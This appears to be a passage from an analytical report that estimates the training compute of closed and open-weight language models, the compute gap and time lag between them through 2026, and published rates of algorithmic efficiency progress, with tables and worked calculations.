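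Other methods use what the model writes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Better training methods can improve reasoning in a model of fixed size, but no amount of reasoning produces an arbitrary date, so the model has to store it. Among 93 open-weight models of known size, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li used this line to convert closed models' accuracy into sizes, with a 90% interval of a factor of 3.2 in either direction:

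| Model | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| GPT-5 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low. Recent Opus models more often decline to answer when they are unsure, and the test counts that as a wrong answer. Above a trillion parameters, the line is also based on only two open-weight models.

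A bigger difficulty in estimating compute is that factual recall follows total parameters more closely than active ones. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and activates 3% of them, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does, then training on 30 trillion tokens would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it activates 12.5%, the same number of tokens would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Li's interval widens this range to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before allowing for any error in the token count.

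*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derives lower bounds on model size from how accurately models continue well-known texts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates parameter counts from response times and token probabilities, with an average error of about 53% for open models above three billion parameters.

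Some research uses rough estimates of closed models' sizes. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a study of how much of models' progress comes from scale, took parameter and token counts for large closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, the only source the researchers knew of. Alan Thompson, the commentator who runs the website, says that an entry of two trillion parameters means anything from roughly one to three trillion. The researchers repeated the analysis without his estimates, and scale remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

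### What a developer's data centers allow

A developer can't use more compute than its chips can supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Running all of them for 90 days at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers would give about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is about 80 times the estimate for GPT-5, although OpenAI had fewer chips when it trained that model.

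The bound is loose because developers also use the same chips to serve customers and run experiments. Counting only the chips at a single site narrows it somewhat. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest data center of December 2025 could complete over 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Three months at that rate is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but a developer can exceed this by connecting several sites or using 8-bit numbers.

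Spending also puts a ceiling on a model's training compute. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, that would buy about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP if all of it went to a single training run. Company-wide compute estimates are improving, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives them for five leading developers, but they don't show how much of the total went into any one model.

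Knowing a developer's computing capacity is more useful for judging whether a model crossed a compute threshold than for estimating its exact compute. Epoch AI has no compute figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it lists both as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP. Each is likely built on a model at least as capable as one already thought to exceed that level, and OpenAI and Google had more than enough chips to reach it.

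### The models of 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's May 2026 table estimates GPT-5's training compute at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 4's at 5.0 × 10²⁶, and labels both estimates "Speculative". Epoch AI defines its labels as 90% intervals, with "Confident" meaning within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. Taken literally, GPT-5's label gives a 90% interval of about 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a roughly thousandfold range.

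Compute estimates may be less uncertain than their labels suggest. Each label reflects the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a model with a fairly good compute estimate can get a lower label because its dataset size is poorly known. The labels also depend on judgment. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate, but GPT-4 is labeled "Likely" in the May 2026 table.

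Analysts can sometimes rank two models by training compute more confidently than they can estimate the compute of either. Epoch AI considered it very likely that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

The May 2026 table gives no figure for most later closed models, including o3, every version of GPT-5 from 5.1 to 5.5, Claude Opus 4 and its successors, and Google's models from Gemini 2.5 Pro onward. A year earlier, Epoch AI had tentatively estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, reasoning that it was larger than Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic may have scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

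*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found the same pattern in a sample of 62 models. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models did not, including every closed model from 2026. The sample isn't a complete list of releases, but the missing values clearly aren't random, and a trend fitted to the closed models with estimates mostly describes 2023 to 2025.

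Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from assumptions about hardware, even when its developer discloses almost nothing. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture, training data or methods of Claude Mythos 5, which it released in 2026. A calculation from hardware gives an estimate of about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. It assumes that a leading developer controlled one to two gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could devote 300 megawatts to pre-training one model, enough to power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. It also assumes three months of training at 40% utilization, using 8-bit numbers, which give an H100 a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

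Each of these inputs is plausible, but none comes from Anthropic. With 16-bit numbers, the result would be half as large. It is also a guess that Anthropic used a run of this size for Mythos 5 rather than another model.

The estimate can be compared with Li's figure for Fable 5's parameter count. Suppose the model activates an eighth of its parameters and Anthropic trained it on 120 tokens per active parameter. That ratio is three times what Meta's experiments suggested for a dense model, since mixture-of-experts models seem to need more data. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then produce a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total, near the top of Li's interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Li's central estimate of 3.5 trillion would imply about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the same assumptions, roughly a ninth as much. The difference is this large because a model with a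 third of the parameters would also train on a third of the tokens.

The newest models are even less well documented. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic don't appear to have disclosed training compute for GPT-6, Gemini 4, Grok 5 or Claude Fable 5, and the recent publications Epoch AI had listed by December 3, 2026 include no new estimate for an individual model. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he thought would be the best model in the world at its site in Abilene, Texas. *GPT 6*, a page on Thompson's website, identifies this model as GPT-6, but Altman didn't give the number of chips or the length of training, and he may have been describing GPT-5.5. R&D World describes Grok 5 as a run with six trillion parameters, but a compute estimate would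 also require the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens.

### What the errors do to a ratio

Suppose a closed model appears to have used ten times as much compute as an open-weight model, and each model's compute estimate has a 90% interval of a factor of three in either direction. If both estimates are off by a factor of three in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as small as 1.1 or as large as 90.

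Both errors are unlikely to be that large at once. If they are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Two factor-of-3 errors then give √2 × log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.67, or a factor of 4.7, and the 90% interval for the tenfold gap runs from about 2 to 47. If closed developers' compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier language models, a tenfold gap is a lag of 17 months, with an interval of about 6 to 29 months.

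The open-weight figure is often accurate to within 30%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the closed model. If the closed model's estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, an estimated tenfold gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. If the estimate is rated "Speculative", which means it is uncertain by a factor of 31, the gap could be anywhere from 0.3 to 310, and it is unclear which model used more compute.

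Errors shared by the open and closed models' estimates partly cancel. An analyst who assumes 40% utilization for both models, when both really reached 30%, still gets the right ratio. Averaging over many pairs of models reduces independent errors, but not errors that affect only the closed models, such as a wrong efficiency assumption used in every imputed figure.

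## How large is the compute gap, and how has it changed?

Grok 4, the largest closed model with a published estimate, took about 13 times as much compute to train as Llama 3.1-405B, the largest open-weight model with a reliable figure. The ratio was about 1.3 when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. The largest known closed training run has since grown tenfold, while no open-weight model has verifiably passed Llama 3.1-405B in more than two years. The real gap is probably wider, because the newest closed models have no published estimates.

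### The lag up to 2024

Epoch AI's November 2024 report, *How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, analyzed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the top open and closed models on technical benchmarks and training compute, according to TIME. Ben Cottier, who led the work, put open models' performance lag at about one year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for advanced open-weight models, gives the report's range as roughly 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

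Individual models give the compute lag:

- OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) in June 2020. BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, passed it in July 2022, after 25 months.
- Google announced PaLM (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) in April 2022. Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, passed it in September 2023, after 17 months.
- GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) came out in March 2023, and Llama 3.1-405B passed it 16 months later.

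At the end of 2024, the compute lag looked stable or slightly shorter than before. Many people expected Meta to publish the weights of Llama 4, its next generation of models, and TIME suggested that this could shrink the gap further.

Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Three years later, no open-weight model has a confirmed figure that high. The lag behind GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which both came out in February 2025 and used several times more training compute than Gemini 1.0 Ultra, has reached 21 months.

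### The largest models since 2022

The table shows the largest open-weight model and the largest closed model released by each date. "Counted" means the figure is 6ND, calculated from the developer's own parameter and token counts. The other labels come from Epoch AI's 2025 and 2026 lists.

| Date | Largest open-weight model (FLOP) | Largest closed model (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | BLOOM, 3.9 × 10²³ (counted) | PaLM, 2.5 × 10²⁴ (counted) | 6.5 |
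| December 2023 | Falcon-180B, 3.8 × 10²⁴ (counted) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ (low-precision) | 13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ (high-precision) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10²⁵ (low-precision) | 1.3 |
| February 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B | GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10²⁶ (revised from 6.4 × 10²⁵) | 10 |
| July 2025 | Llama 3.1-405B | Grok 4, 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 13 |
| December 2026 | Llama 3.1-405B, or possibly Kimi K3 | Grok 4, or a newer model without an estimate | 13 on known figures |

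The ratio of the largest closed model's training compute to the largest open-weight model's fell tenfold in the seven months before July 2024 and rose almost eightfold in the seven months after. It can swing this much because it compares only two models at a time. One unusually large release by Meta nearly closed the gap, and two releases by xAI and OpenAI widened it again.

The compute estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is weak because Epoch AI derived it partly from benchmark scores. If Gemini took no more compute than GPT-4, the ratio for December 2023 would be 5.5 rather than 13. In that case, the largest closed model in July 2024 would have been GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Llama. The GPT-4o estimate also comes from benchmark scores, but the gap was clearly small that summer.

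Epoch AI returned to the subject in an April 2026 essay and found that open-model developers had not fallen very far behind in training compute, but that the gap had grown. It found the same for Chinese developers compared with American ones, though that gap had not grown dramatically. The two results overlap because Chinese companies now develop many of the leading open-weight models. Apart from that essay, Epoch AI's publications on open-weight models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured the lag in scores.

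### Has any open-weight model passed Llama 3.1-405B?

Several models could have taken the record, but each either falls short, has no published weights or lacks a token count.

| Model | Weights published | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | No | 5.2 × 10²⁵ (preliminary) |
| Grok 3 | Promised for early 2026 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
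| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Probably 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | K3's total plus any further training |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | Unknown, perhaps about 10²⁵ |

Among the models with a compute estimate, Grok 2 comes closest to Llama. Epoch AI estimates from the hardware and training time that Grok 2 used a fifth less training compute, so a modest error could mean it used more. xAI sold access to Grok 2 from August 2024 and published the weights a year later.

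Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 while it was still training. With 288 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, it would have used more compute than either Llama 3.1-405B or Gemini 1.0 Ultra. If Meta had released the weights by the middle of 2025, the lag behind Gemini would have been about 18 months, close to the previous two lags. Epoch AI recounts press reports that Meta discussed dropping the model in favor of a closed one. The Llama 4 models that Meta did release have only 17 billion active parameters each. The larger of them, Maverick, took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1-405B. Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026.

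Publishing Grok 3's weights would change the gap most, cutting the ratio of training compute between the largest closed and largest open-weight models from 13 to 1.4 without any new training. When xAI published Grok 2's weights, Elon Musk said that Grok 3's would follow in about six months. Epoch AI's April 2026 essay discusses Grok 3's inefficiency but doesn't mention any release of its weights.

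It is unclear how many tokens the models of late 2026 were trained on. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) confirms that Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4 and that Amazon published Ergo's on December 1. K3 would have needed about 61 trillion training tokens to match Llama 3.1-405B's training compute. If K3 was trained on 33 trillion, as V4-Pro was, K3.1 Pro would have needed about 27 trillion more to reach the record, whereas DeepSeek used less than one trillion for a similar change to its attention layers.

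Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. It would have needed 115 trillion training tokens to match Llama's compute, more than three times V4-Pro's count. With 33 trillion tokens, Ergo's compute would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Ergo is therefore unlikely to hold the training-compute record, while K3 and K3.1 Pro have a real chance, though less than 50%.

In a narrow sense, open-weight models passed Llama 3.1-405B in training compute long ago. The Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3-405B by adding its own post-training to Meta's model, so Tülu's cumulative compute is slightly higher. Epoch AI doesn't count such variants as separate models. That is sensible here, because the extra training is tiny and doesn't show how large a training run open-weight developers can carry out.

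### Why open-weight training runs became smaller

Most leading open-weight models since Llama 3.1-405B have used much less training compute than it did. Epoch AI estimates in its May 2026 data that Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each from a different developer, used between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of Llama's figure.

These are all mixture-of-experts models, a design that DeepSeek-V3 had shown in December 2024 could perform well with relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* names V3 and Llama 3.1-405B as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4 in performance, although V3 took less than a tenth as much compute as Llama. After that, a developer had little reason to train another very large dense model. Limited access to chips probably mattered too, since four of the five developers are Chinese.

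Some developers of open-weight models also keep their largest models closed. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, three times as much as its open-weight Qwen3-235B, though Epoch AI labels that estimate "Speculative". According to Epoch AI, Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others. Part of the compute gap therefore reflects decisions about which models to release, and would exist even if every company had the same number of chips.

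Open-weight training runs are growing again, but perhaps not fast enough to keep pace with closed developers. DeepSeek's compute rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro in 16 months, or 2.2-fold a year. If closed developers' compute grows fivefold a year, the ratio of their compute to DeepSeek's also grows about 2.2-fold a year (5 / 2.2). Moonshot's compute rose faster, from 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2 in July 2025 to between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ for K3 a year later. The middle of that range would be more than a fivefold increase, enough to keep pace, but the lower end would mean that Moonshot is falling behind too.

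### Turning a ratio into a time

Converting a compute ratio into a length of time requires knowing how fast closed developers' training compute grows. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of four- to fivefold. In the table of the largest models, compute rose 200-fold in the 39 months from PaLM to Grok 4, or 5.1-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's current estimate. Starting from GPT-3 instead lowers the rate to about 4.3-fold.

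The lag in years is the time the frontier takes to grow by the ratio r at a growth factor of g a year:

lag = ln(r) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the 13-fold gap between Grok 4 and Llama 3.1-405B is a lag of ln(13) / ln(5), or 1.6 years (19 months). The lag depends only weakly on the growth rate, since it would be 22 months at fourfold growth and 17 months at sixfold. At fivefold growth, an error of a factor of two in either model's compute would shift the lag by five months.

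Another way to measure the lag is to find the first closed model that used as much compute as the open one. V4-Pro came out in April 2026 with slightly under 10²⁵ FLOP. Closed models had passed that level by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, so the lag is 37 months. The formula seems to give a much shorter lag. Grok 4 used about 52 times as much compute as V4-Pro, and ln(52) / ln(5) is 2.5 years, or 29 months.

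The difference comes almost entirely from the date of Grok 4. The formula measures the lag from July 2025, when Grok 4 set the closed-model record, nine months before V4-Pro came out. Adding those nine months gives 38, which is close to the look-back result. The same correction applies to Llama 3.1-405B. The 19 months run back from July 2025 to December 2023, when Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By December 2026, the open-weight record was at a level that closed models had passed 36 months earlier.

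Calculating the ratio from an old closed model understates the gap, and the error grows every month that closed developers publish nothing. If the fivefold trend continued after Grok 4, the closed frontier was at about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP when V4-Pro came out, or about 170 times V4-Pro's training compute. The hardware-based guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos 5 is close to that, but it rests on assumed inputs, so it is hardly independent confirmation.

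By December 2026, the trend would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. Running the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilization would yield 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Both figures fall short of the trend, so it is doubtful that final training runs have kept up with the fivefold rate. The 16-bit figure is 57 times Llama 3.1-405B's compute. For the largest models today, a closed-to-open compute ratio of 13 to 60 seems the most defensible estimate, but the upper half of that range assumes a closed model that nobody outside its developer can confirm.

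### The largest models or the best ones

All the ratios in the table compare the largest models. In August 2025, the most capable closed model was GPT-5, which had an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Among open-weight models, Qwen3-235B has an ECI of 145.8, well above Llama 3.1-405B's 129.0, and took about an eighth of Llama's compute. The four possible ratios are:

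| | Llama 3.1-405B (largest open-weight) | Qwen3-235B (among the best open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (largest closed) | 13 | 104 |
| GPT-5 (best closed) | 1.7 | 14 |

The same month's data can support a compute gap of 1.7 times or 104 times, depending on which models are compared. Comparing the best open-weight model with the best closed one, or the largest with the largest, gives 13 or 14 times. These figures are close partly by coincidence, since the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both speculative, but the two comparisons also agreed in early 2025. For January, Epoch AI offers a rough guess of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, against 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, its open-weight rival. That is a tenfold gap between two of the best models. A few weeks later, GPT-4.5 brought the gap between the largest models to tenfold too.

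The formula can convert only the top row of the table into a compute lag, because GPT-5 was far below the compute frontier. When a closed developer trains a better model with less compute, the best-to-best ratio falls even though open-weight models haven't improved. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to the same score with half the compute, its ratio to Qwen3-235B would have dropped from 14 to 7, but Qwen3-235B's position relative to the closed frontier would not have changed.

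If Grok 4 is excluded as an outlier, GPT-4.5 becomes the largest closed model, and the ratio to Llama 3.1-405B falls only from 13 to 10. Excluding Llama instead matters far more. The largest open-weight model in the summer of 2025 would then have been Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in June 2024 with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or Mistral Large 2, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵. Without these three models, the largest would have been Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, with 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ratio to Grok 4 would have been about 63.

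A comparison of typical leaders gives a gap of about 31-fold. In mid-2025, the latest flagship models of xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI were Grok 4, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Their median training compute is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's tentative estimate for Opus 4. The median for the five open-weight models in the 2026 data is 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is probably the fairest description of how much compute a leading developer on each side was putting into a model, but it has the weakest data, because Epoch AI labels all three closed figures "Speculative".

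### Dates and licenses

Most lags are calculated from release dates because those are public, but developers have their models before they release them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. Meta said in April 2024 that Llama 3.1-405B was still training, and released it that July. The lag between the two models is therefore 20 to 23 months when measured from the end of training, compared with 16 months when measured from release. Release dates understate the lag whenever closed developers spend longer testing a finished model than open-weight developers do.

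A model that starts out closed and is opened later has two release dates. Grok 2 came out 17 months after GPT-4, but its weights could be downloaded only 29 months after GPT-4. Raschka dates open-weight models from the day their weights become public. That date is right for determining when a capability leaves its developer's control, but the earlier date is better for judging how far behind a developer is in training.

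The license affects the measured gap because few of the largest open-weight models come without conditions. Meta's terms for Llama prohibit military use, among other things, and require very large companies to ask for permission. Mistral published Mistral Large 2's weights for research and non-commercial use only. If the Llama models and Mistral Large 2 are excluded, the largest open-weight model with a counted compute figure is Nemotron-4 340B, whose license allows commercial use. Grok 4's training compute is then 28 times that of the largest open-weight model, up from 13 times.

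The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, counts an AI model as open source only if its developer shares the training code and data as well as the model. Meta does not do this, TIME reports. Apertus-70B, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in September 2025 with its code and the means to reconstruct its data, is among the largest models to come close. Its 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens imply 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of Llama 3.1-405B's compute and an eightieth of Grok 4's. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Apertus is 33 months behind Grok 4, while Llama is 19 months behind it.

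## How do better algorithms change what a unit of compute buys?

Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given level of capability, because their methods and data improve. Estimates of the annual reduction range from 1.6-fold to about 60-fold, and most fall between twofold and tenfold. These gains are much of the reason a 2026 model can outperform a 2023 model that used more compute. They don't by themselves narrow the compute gap between closed and open-weight models released at the same time, since both developers can use the same improvements.

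### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

C_eff = m(t) × C

Here C is training compute and m(t) is the efficiency multiplier at date t, which equals 1 at a fixed reference date. Effective compute is therefore the compute that methods from the reference date would have needed to produce an equally good model.

Suppose that in January 2024 a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model with an ECI of 125. A year later, a developer reaches 125 with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the multiplier for January 2025 is 4. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods then has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, as in the first LLaMA family, the model from that run should score 125 + 12 × log₁₀ 4, or about 132.

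In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained successive open-source image classifiers until each matched AlexNet, the best of 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Two language models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers usually estimate how much better the newer one is at equal compute. They then use a scaling law to convert that difference into a multiplier, which is how many times more compute the older methods would need to match the newer ones. The result is very sensitive to the slope of the scaling law. Suppose the law is L = E + A·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute and E is the irreducible loss, and new methods reduce the loss above E by 5% at the same compute. The multiplier is then (1/0.95)^(1/b), which is 3.6 if b is 0.04, 2.8 if b is 0.05 and 2.4 if b is 0.06.

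The multiplier includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

### Estimates from language-model loss

The estimate that people quote most often comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known loss on standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a Chinchilla-style scaling law, in which loss depends on parameters N and tokens D, with one addition. Each parameter and each token could count for more every year:

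N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's year, Y₀ is the reference year, and α′ and β′ are the growth rates of the two efficiencies. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate α′ + β′. The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), so compute efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year (1.8 to 6.3).

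Extended over 2014 to 2023, this rate gives a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so it contributed more to effective compute than better algorithms did. Ho and Besiroglu's team warned that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain as large as 22,000-fold.

The method assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this assumption can distort the result. Suppose the developers with the best algorithms choose to train on less data because they can outperform others without more. Small training runs then do surprisingly well, and the fit attributes too little of the improvement to scale and too much to the passage of time.

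Experiments with fixed methods give an exponent on training data of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. This exponent is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, so Whitfill calculated as a first pass that the rate could be nine times too high. Data efficiency would then grow about 1.1-fold a year instead of about 2.5-fold. However, the estimate would be biased downward if the developers with the best methods also use the most data, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons, including the scale of the models. The objection therefore widens the uncertainty more than it lowers the estimate.

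### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on old texts doesn't capture everything users want, so later studies use benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues modeled capability as k·ln(C) + b. Here C is training compute, k is how much capability rises as ln(C) increases, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They measured k within families of models that share a training recipe, then tracked how b rose among frontier models, excluding distilled ones.

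The average slope was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, both in the paper's own units, which differ from ECI points. Together, these give an increase of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold a year.

Only three model families, all from Meta, had enough data. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives a fourfold gain a year, while the much flatter slope from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1 gained so little from extra compute, and were suspicious of the result. Their full range is from 1 to 50 times a year.

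*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* gives a lower figure. It separates progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the reduction was about 3.5-fold a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the reduction was 11-fold over the same period, or 4.4-fold a year.

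The highest estimates measure a different quantity, which *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) calls catch-up progress. For each score level, Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold.

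Catch-up progress is closer to what an open-weight developer needs, because it includes what later developers learn from the outputs of stronger models and from knowing that a result is possible. But the method is fragile, with results that range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year depending on the score level. The highest figure covers only seven months, starting with Grok 3. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and achieved a similar score with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI points out that this pair, taken literally, implies a fivefold gain in one month, which compounds to 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold, over a year.

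One critic argued that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a lot of compute relative to their scores. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44. The critic then withdrew the objection.

### Estimates from controlled experiments

All these studies observe models that companies chose to train. An experiment can instead change one method at a time and hold the rest fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) does this with small models of up to 29 million parameters. It compares the Transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all language models have used since about 2018, with its predecessor, the LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

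Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 7.9-fold saving at small scale, compared with the 21.7-fold saving expected from multiplying their separate gains. Because improvements overlap, multiplying the gains from a developer's list of them overstates the total saving.

The total efficiency gain at small scale stayed under 100-fold, even with published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, and got a gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Most of that gain arises because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

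Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model design separately. They took a representative public recipe and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12-fold, and moving from the GPT-2 recipe to the OLMo-2 recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Both changes together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give.

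*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, describes a similar case in dollars. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat, a small open project, matches its performance for $73. The essay attributes the 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of the chips (2.5-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and better data (8-fold), though these factors are guesses. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, which is close to the experimental result.

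### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Models from | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Score on ten fairly easy tests | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1× | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro score | About 3.5× | Not given |
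| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | Combined score, lowest-compute models | 16–57× | 2–30,000× |

The ranges aren't comparable because Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation and omits some of the uncertainty from tuning, while Scher's is the spread across score levels.

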